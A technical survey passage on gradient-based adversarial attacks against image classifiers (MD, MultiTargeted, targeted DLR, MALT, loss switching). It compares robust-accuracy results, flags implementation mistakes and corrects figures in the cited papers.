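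6. For the next restart, return to step 2 and use the other term in step 3.

Within each stage the step size falls from 2ε to almost nothing along half a cosine wave:

α = ε · (1 + cos(π · j / J))

Here J is the number of steps in the stage and j counts them from 0. In the first stage the step is 16/255 at the start, 8/255 halfway through and about 0.1/255 at the end. It then jumps back to 16/255 for the second stage. (The printed pseudocode is off by one. It gives the first stage 19 steps and the second 81, the last of which has length zero.)

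A step of 2ε is as wide as the range a pixel may occupy, so the step and the projection put the pixel at one edge of that range wherever it started, unless its gradient is exactly zero. The random start therefore affects the run only through the signs of the gradient there. Similarly, at the switch between stages, the attack computes the margin gradient at the point the first stage reached, then jumps to a corner of the allowed region.

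### Length, step size and order of the stages

Ma and colleagues varied the length of MD's first stage from 5 to 50 of its 100 steps on Bilateral, Sense, Adv-Interp and FeaScatter. The attack was strongest at 25 steps on Bilateral and at 20 on the other three models, and it weakened towards both ends of the range. An earlier version of MD, from their workshop paper, ran for 40 steps and worked best with 20 to 30 of them in the first stage. The best number of first-stage steps was thus similar in both versions, although it was a much larger share of the shorter run. An evaluator who shortens the run should probably cut steps from the second stage, though the two versions also used different step sizes.

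The length of the first stage hardly matters on stronger models. Xie and colleagues tested it on six leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, using a variant of MD that replaces logits with probabilities. Robust accuracy varied by at most 0.07 points across first stages of 15 to 30 steps.

The initial step size made a clearer difference. Ma and colleagues tried values from 2/255 to 20/255 in the first stage and found that larger ones worked better on all four defences. They recommend between 2ε and 3ε, although the largest value they tested was 2.5ε. The projection cuts back any first step longer than 2ε, so starting above 2ε only keeps the later steps long for more of the stage.

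The steps also have to shrink, because a run that always moved by 2ε would only visit corners. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) identifies step sizes that never decay as one cause of instability in signed attacks, whose success rate can drop sharply as iterations increase. MD is partly protected from this because it stores the best point it has visited.

Ma and colleagues also ran two tests on Adv-Interp, one without the second stage and one with the order of the stages reversed. They ran each test once for each version of the attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

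| Version of the attack | Journal article | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Single term, then full margin | 45.07 | 45.33 |
| Single term only | 45.72 | 50.32 |
| Full margin, then single term | 47.08 | 51.59 |

These figures had to be converted from the published "attack success rates", which are defined in two ways. In the journal article's ablation table, the success rate is the number of points the model's accuracy falls from 90.25%, its accuracy on unaltered images. The full attack's success rate of 45.18 therefore corresponds to a robust accuracy of 45.07%. In the workshop ablations and in other tables of the same journal article, the success rate is 100 minus robust accuracy, which also counts images that the model got wrong before any attack. Applying that definition to 45.18 would give a robust accuracy of 54.82%, almost ten points too high.

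Leaving out the second stage weakened the attack by five points in the workshop version but by only 0.65 in the journal version. The step sizes probably explain the difference. The workshop version kept the step at 2ε throughout the first stage, so the search could not settle until the second stage, where the step was ε/4. In the journal version, the first stage already ended with tiny steps.

Attacking z_max alone loses little strength on Adv-Interp, but on the network with standard adversarial training from the label-smoothing experiment, it was almost 15 points weaker than the full attack. The Adv-Interp result is therefore not enough reason for an evaluator to drop the second stage.

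One attack in that experiment kept MD's step schedule but maximised the full margin from start to finish, so comparing it with MD comes closest to a controlled test of the split itself. Starting with a single term, as MD does, gained 2.2 points on the adversarially trained network and 1.8 on the smoothed one. Ma and colleagues report no such comparison for the four defences where PGD failed worst.

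### The first stage as a search for a starting point

Ma and colleagues also describe MD as an initialisation method, in which the first stage looks for a good starting point for attacking the full margin. Output diversified initialisation (ODI) does something similar in two steps. In attacks on Adv-Interp using five images, the gradient imbalance ratio swung widely after ODI's two steps but stayed low under MD.

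Before the first stage, the workshop version moved the image one step of 2ε against the term that the stage would leave out. If the first stage used z_max, this step raised z_y, the true class's logit. On Adv-Interp, this start gave a robust accuracy of 45.33%, compared with 53.68% from a random start. The result fits the earlier finding that an attack on this model can succeed by moving in a direction that raises z_y.

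The journal version returned to random starts and did just as well, at 45.07%. It also used more steps and the cosine schedule, so the special start may have been compensating for a weaker search. Ma and colleagues do not report testing the special start with the new schedule.

The jump at the switch limits how far the first stage can be interpreted as an initialisation, because the second stage inherits only the gradient signs at the first stage's end point. On Adv-Interp, the first stage also found nearly all the errors by itself, so it did more than provide a starting point. If the first stage does help mainly by setting where the second begins, running it on a different complete loss might work equally well, which is the idea behind loss switching.

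An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that MD depends heavily on its large signed steps. They replaced the signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel and carries over past gradients. On six leading models, this weakened PGD on the margin loss by 0.6 to 1.2 points and MD by 2.1 to 4.8. With Adam, MD was weaker than PGD on five of the six models, possibly because Adam carries the first stage's gradients into the second.

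### Mistakes that weaken the attack

Ma and colleagues released their code, but evaluators often rewrite attacks to fit their own software. Three details are worth checking in any implementation, including the official one, because getting them wrong makes the model look more robust without producing an error message.

Each run tries only one term, and which term comes first depends on how the restarts are numbered. The published schedule numbers them from 1 and begins with −z_y. If they are numbered from 0, as in many programming languages, the same formula begins with z_max. Two evaluators who each report "MD, one restart" may therefore have run different attacks. Using at least two restarts and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds avoids this problem. Two restarts take 200 gradient evaluations per image. The journal article does not state how many restarts produced its main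 MD results.

The second restart should add steps to the budget instead of dividing it. Splitting 100 steps between two restarts weakened Xie and colleagues' variant by up to 0.08 points, and splitting them among five weakened it by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

**The best point must be the one with the highest full margin.** The pseudocode in Ma and colleagues' preprint compares points by a loss without specifying the stage, so a programmer could easily use whichever loss the attack is currently maximising. Suppose the first stage, on z_max, reaches a point where z_max is 2.5 and z_y is 3. The classifier is still right, and the stage's loss is 2.5. The second stage then finds a point where z_max is 2.4 and z_y is 2, so the classifier is wrong and the margin is 0.4. Code that compares 0.4 with 2.5 will discard this adversarial example and return the earlier point, which is still classified correctly.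 With positive logits, this mistake does the most harm in restarts that begin with z_max. Testing the prediction after every step and keeping the first error found is safer still.

**An attack succeeds only if the image is still misclassified after clipping to valid pixel values.** In the pseudocode, the projection inside the loop enforces only the perturbation bound, and the algorithm clips pixels to the valid range once, after the last restart. A pixel that is black in the original can spend the whole run at −8/255 and return to 0 at the end, which may undo a misclassification that depended on such pixels. Clipping at every step avoids this and keeps the attack from following gradients computed at invalid images. The evaluator should run the final clipped image through the classifier again.

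### Results on the defences with suspected imbalance

The next table compares MD with other attacks on the four defences where using z_max alone as the loss had beaten the margin loss. The figures, from Ma and colleagues' journal article, are robust accuracy in per cent. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, first finds a misclassified image, ignoring the perturbation bound, and then shrinks the perturbation. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's standard ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings.

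| Attack | Adv-Interp | FeaScatter | Bilateral | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.05 | 69.35 | 61.20 | 60.61 |
| Auto-PGD on DLR | 52.87 | 51.82 | 46.36 | 50.54 |
| ODI | 50.85 | 44.89 | 44.73 | 46.32 |
| FAB | 43.96 | 43.78 | 43.79 | 42.24 |
| MD | 45.07 | 42.16 | 39.39 | 39.91 |
| AutoAttack | 36.46 | 36.65 | 36.61 | 34.19 |

MD was the strongest single attack on three of the models, but FAB beat it on Adv-Interp by 1.1 points. In the workshop paper, FAB had also beaten the 40-step version of MD on FeaScatter and Sense. Ma and colleagues think FAB does well because its first steps go outside the perturbation bound, where the gradients are better balanced, and they cite this as a reason for MD's large steps. But the comparison is loose, because MD projects the image back after every step and so never uses a gradient from outside the bound.

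AutoAttack found many errors that MD missed. Relative to AutoAttack's figures, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 25 to 37 points, and MD removed 76% to 89% of that overestimate. On Adv-Interp, MD's estimate was still 8.6 points too high. Much of the remaining gap comes from errors toward wrong classes that MD never tries, because it attacks only the leading one. A multi-targeted version of MD finds most of those errors.

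In the workshop paper, Ma and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two losses and the same step-size rule, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracies (mislabelled as success rates in the table's caption) of 69.36% on Adv-Interp, 62.03% on FeaScatter, 58.26% on Bilateral and 54.80% on Sense, only three to seven points below PGD. Switching to DLR lowered these by a further 6 to 20 points. Large steps alone were clearly not enough on these models, although Auto-PGD on cross-entropy almost broke Fu and colleagues' smoothed network.

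The SPSA experiment described earlier showed that MD's losses also help without gradients. But SPSA with these losses left robust accuracy 11 to 15 points higher than MD did with gradients, and it took 8,192 random samples at each of 100 iterations, or about 819,000 per image. An evaluator with access to the gradients has little reason to use SPSA, except to check whether the gradients are the problem.

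These results are now mostly of historical interest. All four defences date from 2019 or 2020. Under PGD, Adv-Interp scored well above every other CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, including a network that held up far better under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, all four score below a network with standard adversarial training, which kept 44.45% accuracy. MD's advantage was much smaller outside this group. It beat the best other single attack by 1.4 points on R-WRN, the most robust model in the comparison, and by 0.6 points on the standard adversarially trained network.

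The journal's main table has near-identical rows for max-margin adversarial training (MMA) and dynamic adversarial training, and one of them, probably the dynamic row, is unreliable. The dynamic row gives a clean accuracy of 84.36%, but the article's other tables give that figure for MMA and 84.48% for dynamic training. The row also lists an MD result of 44.94% and a gain of 0.48 points over the best other attack. Since the best other result is 44.30%, that gain would require an MD result of 43.82%. Ma and colleagues' preprint reports 43.82% in a row labelled MMA, with a clean accuracy of 84.48%. The preprint seems to have swapped the two labels, so its separate figures for MMA, quoted in the previous section, most likely describe dynamic training.

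### Whether MD alone beats AutoAttack on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues claim that MD alone outperforms the AutoAttack ensemble on two ImageNet models, XCiT-S (a vision transformer) and FastAT (a ResNet-50 trained with a fast form of adversarial training). On XCiT-S, at a perturbation bound of 4/255, MD reduced robust accuracy to 40.26%, compared with 41.78% for AutoAttack.

The two numbers come from different evaluations. Ma and colleagues ran MD themselves but took the AutoAttack result from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. For FastAT, they report 53.82% accuracy on unaltered images, while RobustBench lists 55.62%. That measurement involves no attack, so the two evaluations probably used different test images or prepared them differently, for example by resizing or cropping. The 1.8-point discrepancy is larger than the 1.5-point advantage claimed on XCiT-S. A model that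 classifies fewer unaltered images correctly will usually also classify fewer correctly under any attack.

AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than MD on every model where both were tested under matching conditions. Xie and colleagues report this for 11 ImageNet models, with differences of 0.16 to 0.68 points, and for 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The same is true of all 20 CIFAR-10 models for which Ma and colleagues give both results. The 11 ImageNet models do not include XCiT-S or FastAT, and Xie and colleagues gave MD only one restart, so a direct test might still give a different result, but the ImageNet claim is unsupported until someone runs one.

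### How MD has fared since

The same figures can also be read in MD's favour, since it came within 0.7 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models with 100 steps, while AutoAttack needs up to 4,900. Xie and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MD, kept its two stages and step schedule for their own attack because the design already combined several useful tricks. They replaced the logits with probabilities, which lowered robust accuracy by up to another 0.55 points. An attack that switches between complete losses was weaker than MD on most of the CIFAR models but stronger on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models.

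MD now adds little as an extra attack on leading models. On ten CIFAR-10 models, running it after Xie and colleagues' attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.17 points. When three further attacks had also run first, MD lowered it by at most 0.06 points. None of these models is known to have strongly imbalanced gradients, so the figures are a poor guide to how much MD would add against a new defence that uses heavy label smoothing or an unusual training loss.

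The staged attack in *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first minimises the probability of the true class, then raises the highest wrong-class probability relative to the others over several stages. They argue that starting with the true class narrows the search. The first stage resembles MD's −z_y stage, but it attacks a complete loss, because the gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, a positive number, and signed steps on either are therefore identical. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, SDM fooled the classifier on 58.79% of CIFAR-10 images in 500 steps, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with MD, so it is unclear which is stronger.

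## Attacking one wrong class at a time

The MD attack splits the margin loss into its two terms, but its second stage still targets whichever wrong class has the highest logit at each step. If no allowed perturbation can make the classifier predict that class, the attack can use its whole run on it even when another wrong class is achievable. A class-by-class attack targets each wrong class in a separate run. Gowal and colleagues call their version MultiTargeted.

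### The procedure

For one image with true class y, the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the original image through the classifier and rank the wrong classes by logit, highest first. Keep all of them, or only the top T to save computation.
2. Take the next class t on the list and pick a random starting point within the perturbation bound.
3. Run PGD on the logit difference z_t − z_y for a fixed number of steps.
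4. After every step, check the prediction. If it is wrong, stop and count the image as broken.
5. Otherwise return to step 2. After the last class, go through the list again if the budget allows more restarts per class.

The check in step 4 should accept any wrong prediction. If z_t exceeds z_y, the classifier is wrong, but a third class may have the highest logit. A run aimed at t may also produce an error before z_t exceeds z_y. Code that accepts only predictions of t will discard valid adversarial examples.

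With nine wrong classes to target, 100 steps and one restart per class, the attack takes up to 900 gradient evaluations per image. Gowal and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and cut it to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 after three quarters of the steps. The initial step size is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation bound of 8/255.

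### An example with two wrong classes

Gowal and colleagues motivate the attack with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. The functions below behave like those in their sketch. The original input is 0, the bound is 1, and the wrong classes are A and B.

z_A − z_y = −1 + 0.5x

z_B − z_y = −1 − 1.5x

The classifier never predicts class A, because that class's logit difference reaches only −0.5, at x = 1. It predicts class B to the left of x = −2/3. The margin is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at 0. A margin attack that starts to the right of 0 climbs to x = 1, where the classifier is correct, while one that starts to the left climbs to x = −1, where the classifier is wrong. A uniformly random start succeeds half the time, so at least one of two independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

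Attacking the two wrong classes, A and B, in separate runs always succeeds, because only one run has to succeed. The run for A ends at x = 1 and fails, but the run for B reaches the adversarial example at x = −1 from any starting point.

Larger steps fixed the margin attack in the earlier one-dimensional example, but they do not help here. At x = 1 the margin still slopes upwards to the right, so the attack never moves back to the left. Cross-entropy does better. Its lowest point is at about x = 0.55, so 77% of starting points lead left and two restarts succeed 95% of the time. This advantage depends on the steeper slope of class B, and with a shallower slope cross-entropy can do worse than the margin.

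In a more extreme illustration by Gowal and colleagues, attacking the margin with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time, which implies that the starting points that lead to the error cover about 13% of the range.

### A guarantee for linear classifiers

Suppose the logits are linear functions of the pixels, z = Wx + b, and the allowed region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A per-pixel bound gives such a region. Then, if an adversarial example exists, running the attack once for each wrong class will find one, provided each run reaches the maximum of its logit difference.

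The proof starts from the shape of each logit difference. Writing w_t for the row of W that belongs to class t,

z_t − z_y = (w_t − w_y) · x + (b_t − b_y)

For a linear classifier, the objective for one wrong class is linear in x, so any local peak in a convex region is also a global one. If some allowed point x* has a higher value than x, the value rises steadily along the line from x to x*. Because the region is convex, every point on that line is allowed, so x cannot be a local peak. The margin lacks this property because it is the maximum of several linear functions, which can rise in opposite directions, as a V-shaped function does.

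The order in which one takes the two maxima makes no difference:

max over x of [max over t of (z_t − z_y)] = max over t of [max over x of (z_t − z_y)]

The left side is the highest margin within the bound, which is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. The right side is the best result of the class-by-class runs. If the left side is positive, at least one run must end at a misclassified input.

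Under a per-pixel bound, the maximum for class t is also easy to write down. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w_t − w_y, which raises the logit difference by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries. One signed step of 2ε gets there from any starting point. (Clipping to valid pixel values shortens some of the moves but leaves the argument intact.)

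Gowal and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that are linear only inside the allowed region, since the attack never leaves it. They describe MultiTargeted as stronger than ordinary PGD under these conditions, but "at least as strong" would be more accurate because a margin attack sometimes has only one local maximum to find.

They also simulated how often the margin attack fails on linear classifiers. Each classifier had one input, and its weights and biases were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They placed the original input at 0, allowed the attack to move it by at most 1, and took the class with the highest bias as the true one. Over a million trials with three classes, the margin attack with two restarts found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable, because every peak of the margin is then an error,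 and 92.39% when only one was. These figures imply that about half of the inputs with an adversarial example had only one reachable wrong class.

When there were more classes, the margin attack again did worse if fewer of them were reachable. Gowal and colleagues consider a small number of reachable classes the mark of a good classifier, so ordinary PGD may be least reliable on the best models. The percentages come from random weights, so they don't show how large the effect is in a trained network.

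### Where the guarantee fails

When a network is nonlinear inside the allowed region, even a single logit difference can have low local maxima. This happens in the two-class example of imbalanced gradients. That example has only one wrong class, so the logit difference is the margin, and a class-by-class attack stalls at the same point as an ordinary attack.

The theorem's guarantee requires the logits to be linear in the pixels. Gowal and colleagues argue that it still holds if the allowed inputs produce a convex set of logit vectors, but convexity is not quite enough. Suppose a classifier with one input and two classes keeps z_y at 0 while the other logit rises and falls several times across the allowed range. The possible logit vectors form a line segment, which is convex, yet gradient ascent can still stop at one of the lower peaks.

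When the sets are not convex, neither attack is always better. In one constructed example with two inputs and three classes, the margin attack succeeds from more starting points than the class-by-class attack, but a slight shift of the input reverses the result.

The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of trained networks under each attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bound was 0.3. PGD and MultiTargeted each used 1,000 steps per run, with 1,800 runs per image on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10.

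| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD + MultiTargeted | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 | 88.18 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 | 44.03 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

Ordinary PGD beat MultiTargeted on MNIST by 0.22 points, or 22 of the 10,000 test images. With a tenth as many runs, its lead was 0.4 points, with accuracy under attack of 88.49% against 88.89%. MultiTargeted caught up when Gowal and colleagues gave it nine times as many restarts per class. On a much smaller MNIST network, MultiTargeted won with equal budgets, 73.56% against 74.13%. Gowal and colleagues concluded that the larger networks are too far from linear, so a run needs a lucky starting point whichever class it targets, and dividing the restarts among nine classes leaves too few for each.

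To test this explanation, they measured how much each logit's gradient varies around a test image. They computed the gradient at 100 random allowed points and stacked the results in a matrix, whose singular values show how widely the gradients' directions vary. If the logit is linear, all 100 gradients are the same and only one singular value is above zero. The singular values were more concentrated for the small MNIST network than for two larger ones, and more so for three CIFAR-10 networks than for any of the MNIST networks.

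The ranking fits the attack results, but it is based on ten test images per dataset and six networks. The measure also doesn't detect when the gradient reverses along the same axis. The logit then rises and falls, but there is still only one singular value above zero.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) provide newer evidence from larger models in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. They moved images to the edge of the allowed region in 100 small steps and compared the gradient at each step with the one at the start. On robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gradient changed very little in random directions and more in the direction an attack would take. They describe the networks as almost linear at this scale. But they found that the logits looked less linear for one image that AutoAttack had failed to break, and they suspect this is typical of images that are hard to attack.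 If so, the linear approximation is least accurate for the images on which a better attack could make a difference.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

MultiTargeted beat PGD by 0.46 percentage points on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and by 0.63 on TRADES. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's optimiser, loss and step size for each model but kept one setting for MultiTargeted, so tuning does not explain this advantage. But tuning had a larger effect than splitting by class. The TRADES leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under an attack with 1,000 steps, and tuned PGD lowered this to 54.05% with 50 steps and 20 restarts.

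Another experiment varied T, the number of classes MultiTargeted targets, and gave PGD the same total number of steps each time. PGD soon stopped improving with more restarts. MultiTargeted outperformed it with only the top two classes on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, one restart per class was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts.

In the ImageNet experiment, a network with extra denoising layers also looked more robust than the same network without them under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. A single-loss attack can therefore mislead even an evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is more robust.

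The combined attack in the table, PGD + MultiTargeted, adds a run on the full margin to each round of nine logit differences, which takes 11% more computation. It improved on MultiTargeted by 0.07 points on MNIST, by 0.02 on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and not at all on TRADES. It is a sensible default when an evaluator does not know how close to linear a network is, although on MNIST it still lost to PGD. (The abstract by Gowal and colleagues presents the combined attack's 88.36% as a first place on the MNIST leaderboard. Their own tuned PGD had the better score.)

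### The targeted DLR loss

Croce and Hein adapted their DLR loss to a chosen wrong class t. With z_π1, z_π3 and z_π4 for the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits,

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator differs from the one in ordinary DLR because t may be the class with the third-largest logit. If the image is still classified correctly, the old denominator would then be z_y − z_t, the same as the numerator without its minus sign. The loss would stay at −1 under small changes to the image, so its gradient would be zero. The new formula needs at least four classes.

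For the logits (3, 1, 0.5, −1) with the first class true, the denominator is 3 − (0.5 − 1)/2 = 3.25. The targeted DLR loss is −0.62 for the second class, −0.77 for the third and −1.23 for the fourth. The last value is below −1, so the range from −1 to 0, which is useful for checking code for ordinary DLR, does not apply to the targeted version.

The division also makes the loss increase with z_y whenever z_t is below the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so the attack gains by making the classifier favour the true class more. In this example, raising z_y from 3 to 4 raises the loss for the fourth class from −1.23 to −1.18. The loss is also not linear in the logits, so the proof for MultiTargeted does not apply to it.

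Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on ordinary DLR with five restarts and on targeted DLR with one run for each of nine target classes. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The differences were mostly between one and four points, but reached about 12 on FeaScatter, Adv-Interp and Sense, three of the defences with suspected imbalanced gradients. The targeted runs used 900 steps per image and the ordinary runs used 500, so part of the smaller differences may come from the extra computation. On MNIST the targeted version was worse on six of nine models and better on two, which is consistent with the MNIST results for MultiTargeted.

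### Splitting by class and by term together

Ma and colleagues combined the two kinds of splitting in a multi-targeted version of MD. For each wrong class t, the attack takes 20 steps on either z_t or −z_y, then 80 on z_t − z_y, with step sizes that start large and shrink as in MD. On CIFAR-10 this takes 900 steps per image. As in ordinary MD, each run uses only one of the two terms in its first stage, so a single pass through the classes tries only half of the possible first stages.

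The table compares it with three other class-by-class attacks by robust accuracy, in per cent. The version of FAB used here searches for the boundary of one wrong class at a time.

| Attack | Adv-Interp | FeaScatter | Bilateral | Sense | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted | 66.30 | 43.37 | 57.51 | 48.40 | 44.67 |
| FAB | 39.10 | 38.54 | 38.36 | 35.50 | 45.29 |
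| Targeted DLR | 37.53 | 37.29 | 38.55 | 35.94 | 44.52 |
| Multi-targeted MD | 37.54 | 36.72 | 37.03 | 34.87 | 44.49 |

Splitting by class helped MD a good deal on the first four models, where ordinary MD had left robust accuracy 2.4 to 7.5 points higher, compared with 0.2 points higher on the network with standard adversarial training.

Splitting the loss by term adds much less once an attack already covers every class. On 16 of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested, multi-targeted MD was within 0.06 points of the best other class-by-class attack, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. Its lead on the other four was 0.57 points for FeaScatter, 0.63 for Sense, 1.33 for Bilateral and 0.27 for the defence listed as max-margin adversarial training. These gains may not come from the split, because the other attacks also used different step sizes. Running MD's step schedule on z_t − z_y alone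 would settle this, but the published tests on Adv-Interp only cover dropping the second stage, which raised robust accuracy to 37.69%, and reversing the two stages, which raised it to 38.78%.

MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class separately, left Adv-Interp with 66.30% accuracy, nearly 29 points more than targeted DLR did. Compared with untargeted PGD at the same step size, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by a further 26 points on FeaScatter, 12 on Sense, 7 on Adv-Interp and 4 on Bilateral. The benefit of attacking classes separately therefore varies widely, even among defences with similar weaknesses.

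The step size is a likely reason for the poor result. Ma and colleagues ran MultiTargeted with a constant step of 0.8/255, a tenth of the bound, whereas Gowal and colleagues had started at about 25/255 and reduced the step during the run. The baseline in the table is therefore a weaker attack than the original. Targeted DLR uses Auto-PGD, which begins with steps of 16/255. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy also starts with large steps but did little better than PGD on Adv-Interp, so an attack on this model seems to need both large steps and a separate run for each class. The small constant step common in older PGD code is a poor choice for a class-by-class attack.

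### How many classes to attack

With ten classes, there is little reason to leave out any wrong class, because nine runs of 100 steps take only 900 gradient evaluations per image. Attacking every wrong class this way would take 9,900 evaluations on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 99,900 on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Croce and Hein therefore attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, whatever the dataset. Xie and colleagues also use nine targets, with 100 steps for each, on all three datasets. On ImageNet, nine targets are less than 1% of the wrong classes.

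A wrong class with a higher logit can be harder to reach than one with a lower logit. Melamed and colleagues compare the gap between two logits to a distance, and the length of the gradient of their difference to a speed. Suppose class A trails the true class by 1 and its logit difference has a gradient of length 0.5, while class B trails by 3 with a gradient of length 3. If the network is linear, dividing each gap by its gradient length gives how far the attack must move the image, which is 2 to reach A but only 1 to reach B.

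Their method, MALT, computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nine that appear nearest. The ranking takes one backward pass per candidate, which adds 100 passes to the attack's 900 steps. The score as printed is negative for every wrong class, so the best targets are the classes with scores closest to zero, although the paper's lemma takes the minimum. The lemma also assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For a per-pixel bound, the same reasoning gives a ratio that uses the sum of the absolute gradient values instead of the gradient's length, as in the formula for the linear classifier above.

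MALT found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed, including two for classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. But its robust accuracy figures were only 0.02 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's on five ImageNet networks, or one to three images out of 5,000, and 0 to 0.07 points below on four CIFAR-100 networks. Ranking all the classes instead of 100 did not change the result on the one ImageNet network where Melamed and colleagues tried it. They still attacked only nine classes per image, so the experiment does not show how many more errors attacking more classes would find.

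Class-by-class attacks remain useful on leading models even after a strong single-loss attack. Xie and colleagues tried several kinds of second attack after their own on ten CIFAR-10 networks. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered robust accuracy the most, by a further 0.05 to 0.52 percentage points.

Nine targets are a reasonable default for networks with 100 or 1,000 classes, but the evidence for this comes from adversarially trained models near the top of the leaderboards. For an unfamiliar defence, an evaluator can take a few hundred images that survived the first nine runs and target the next 20 or 50 classes on each. If these attacks succeed on more than a handful of the images, nine targets were too few.

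## Switching between whole losses during a run

A class-by-class attack needs a separate run for every class it targets. Loss switching gets some of the same variety from a single run by changing the surrogate loss partway through and continuing from the perturbation found so far. MD also changes its loss during a run, but it starts with only one of the margin loss's two terms, while loss switching maximises a complete loss at every stage.

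### The procedure

Antoniou and colleagues divide a run into equal stages, one for each loss. Their three-stage attack on one image, with 100 steps in total, goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, without random noise.
2. Take 34 steps of signed PGD on cross-entropy.
3. Continue from the point reached with 33 steps on the margin loss.
4. Continue again with 33 steps on the DLR loss.

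The two-stage versions use two of the losses for 50 steps each. In the main experiments, the step size is a constant ε/4, or 2/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 bound. The attack takes 100 gradient evaluations, the same as PGD on one loss.

The attack's original code returns the best point visited instead of the last one. Cross-entropy, margin and DLR loss values cannot be compared, so an evaluator who reimplements the attack should check the prediction after every step and keep the first misclassified point.

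### An example with two inputs

Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear classifier that has two inputs, a and b, and three classes:

z_1 = 0.3a − 0.3b

z_2 = a − 0.01b

z_3 = −0.25a + 0.75b

The original input is (−0.45, −0.8) and its true class is 1. The bound limits the straight-line distance from the original input, so PGD follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. Each step is twice as long as the bound's radius.

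The example cannot work with the printed radius of 0.4, because no adversarial point exists within that radius. At the start, z_2 − z_1 is −0.547 and z_3 − z_1 is −0.593. Moving a distance r in the best direction increases each difference by r times the length of its gradient, which is 0.758 for class 2 and 1.185 for class 3. At r = 0.4, the differences are still negative, at −0.244 and −0.118. The difference reaches zero at a radius of 0.50 for class 3 and 0.72 for class 2. Changing the radius to 0.55 produces the behaviour the paper describes.

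PGD on the margin loss then targets class 2, whose logit is 0.046 higher than that of class 3 at the start. The first step reaches the edge of the allowed disc. Class 2 still has the higher logit there, so every later step returns to the same point, which the classifier labels correctly. Cross-entropy adds the gradients of the two classes with almost equal weights, 0.27 and 0.26, and because the gradient of class 3 is longer, the sum points more towards that class. After one cross-entropy step, class 3 has the higher logit, and switching to the margin loss then moves the attack directly to the best point for class 3.

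The table gives the final margin for three radii. A positive value means that the attack succeeded.

| Radius | Margin only | Cross-entropy only | Cross-entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (as printed) | −0.244 | −0.170 | −0.118 |
| 0.52 | −0.153 | −0.030 | 0.024 |
| 0.55 | −0.130 | 0.006 | 0.059 |

At a radius of 0.55, cross-entropy also succeeds alone, but barely. Between about 0.50 and 0.54, each loss fails alone but the combination succeeds, which is stronger evidence for switching than the original example.

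At a radius of 0.55, PGD on the margin would also find the error from about 46% of uniformly random starting points. A separate run for each wrong class would always find it, because the classifier is linear. Switching is useful here because it finds class 3 in one run without needing a favorable starting point.

### Results on 25 robust models

The main experiment covered 25 adversarially trained models from RobustBench: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every attack ran for 100 steps with no restarts or random noise, so the results were deterministic. The three-stage attack and both two-stage attacks that began with cross-entropy beat all three single-loss attacks on every model.

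The next table shows how many percentage points lower each attack brought robust accuracy than the best single loss did on the same model, averaged over the models for each dataset.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, margin | Cross-entropy, DLR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | 2.09 | 2.12 | 2.11 |

The published averages for cross-entropy with DLR are larger, at 1.39, 1.19 and 2.29 points, because Antoniou and colleagues compare each pair only with the better of its own two losses. DLR was weaker than the margin on all 25 models, so the pair that contains it usually had a weaker baseline. The three versions are practically equal against a common baseline, so an evaluator can choose the simplest.

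Antoniou and colleagues think a third stage adds so little because it shortens the other two. They suggest testing this with more steps.

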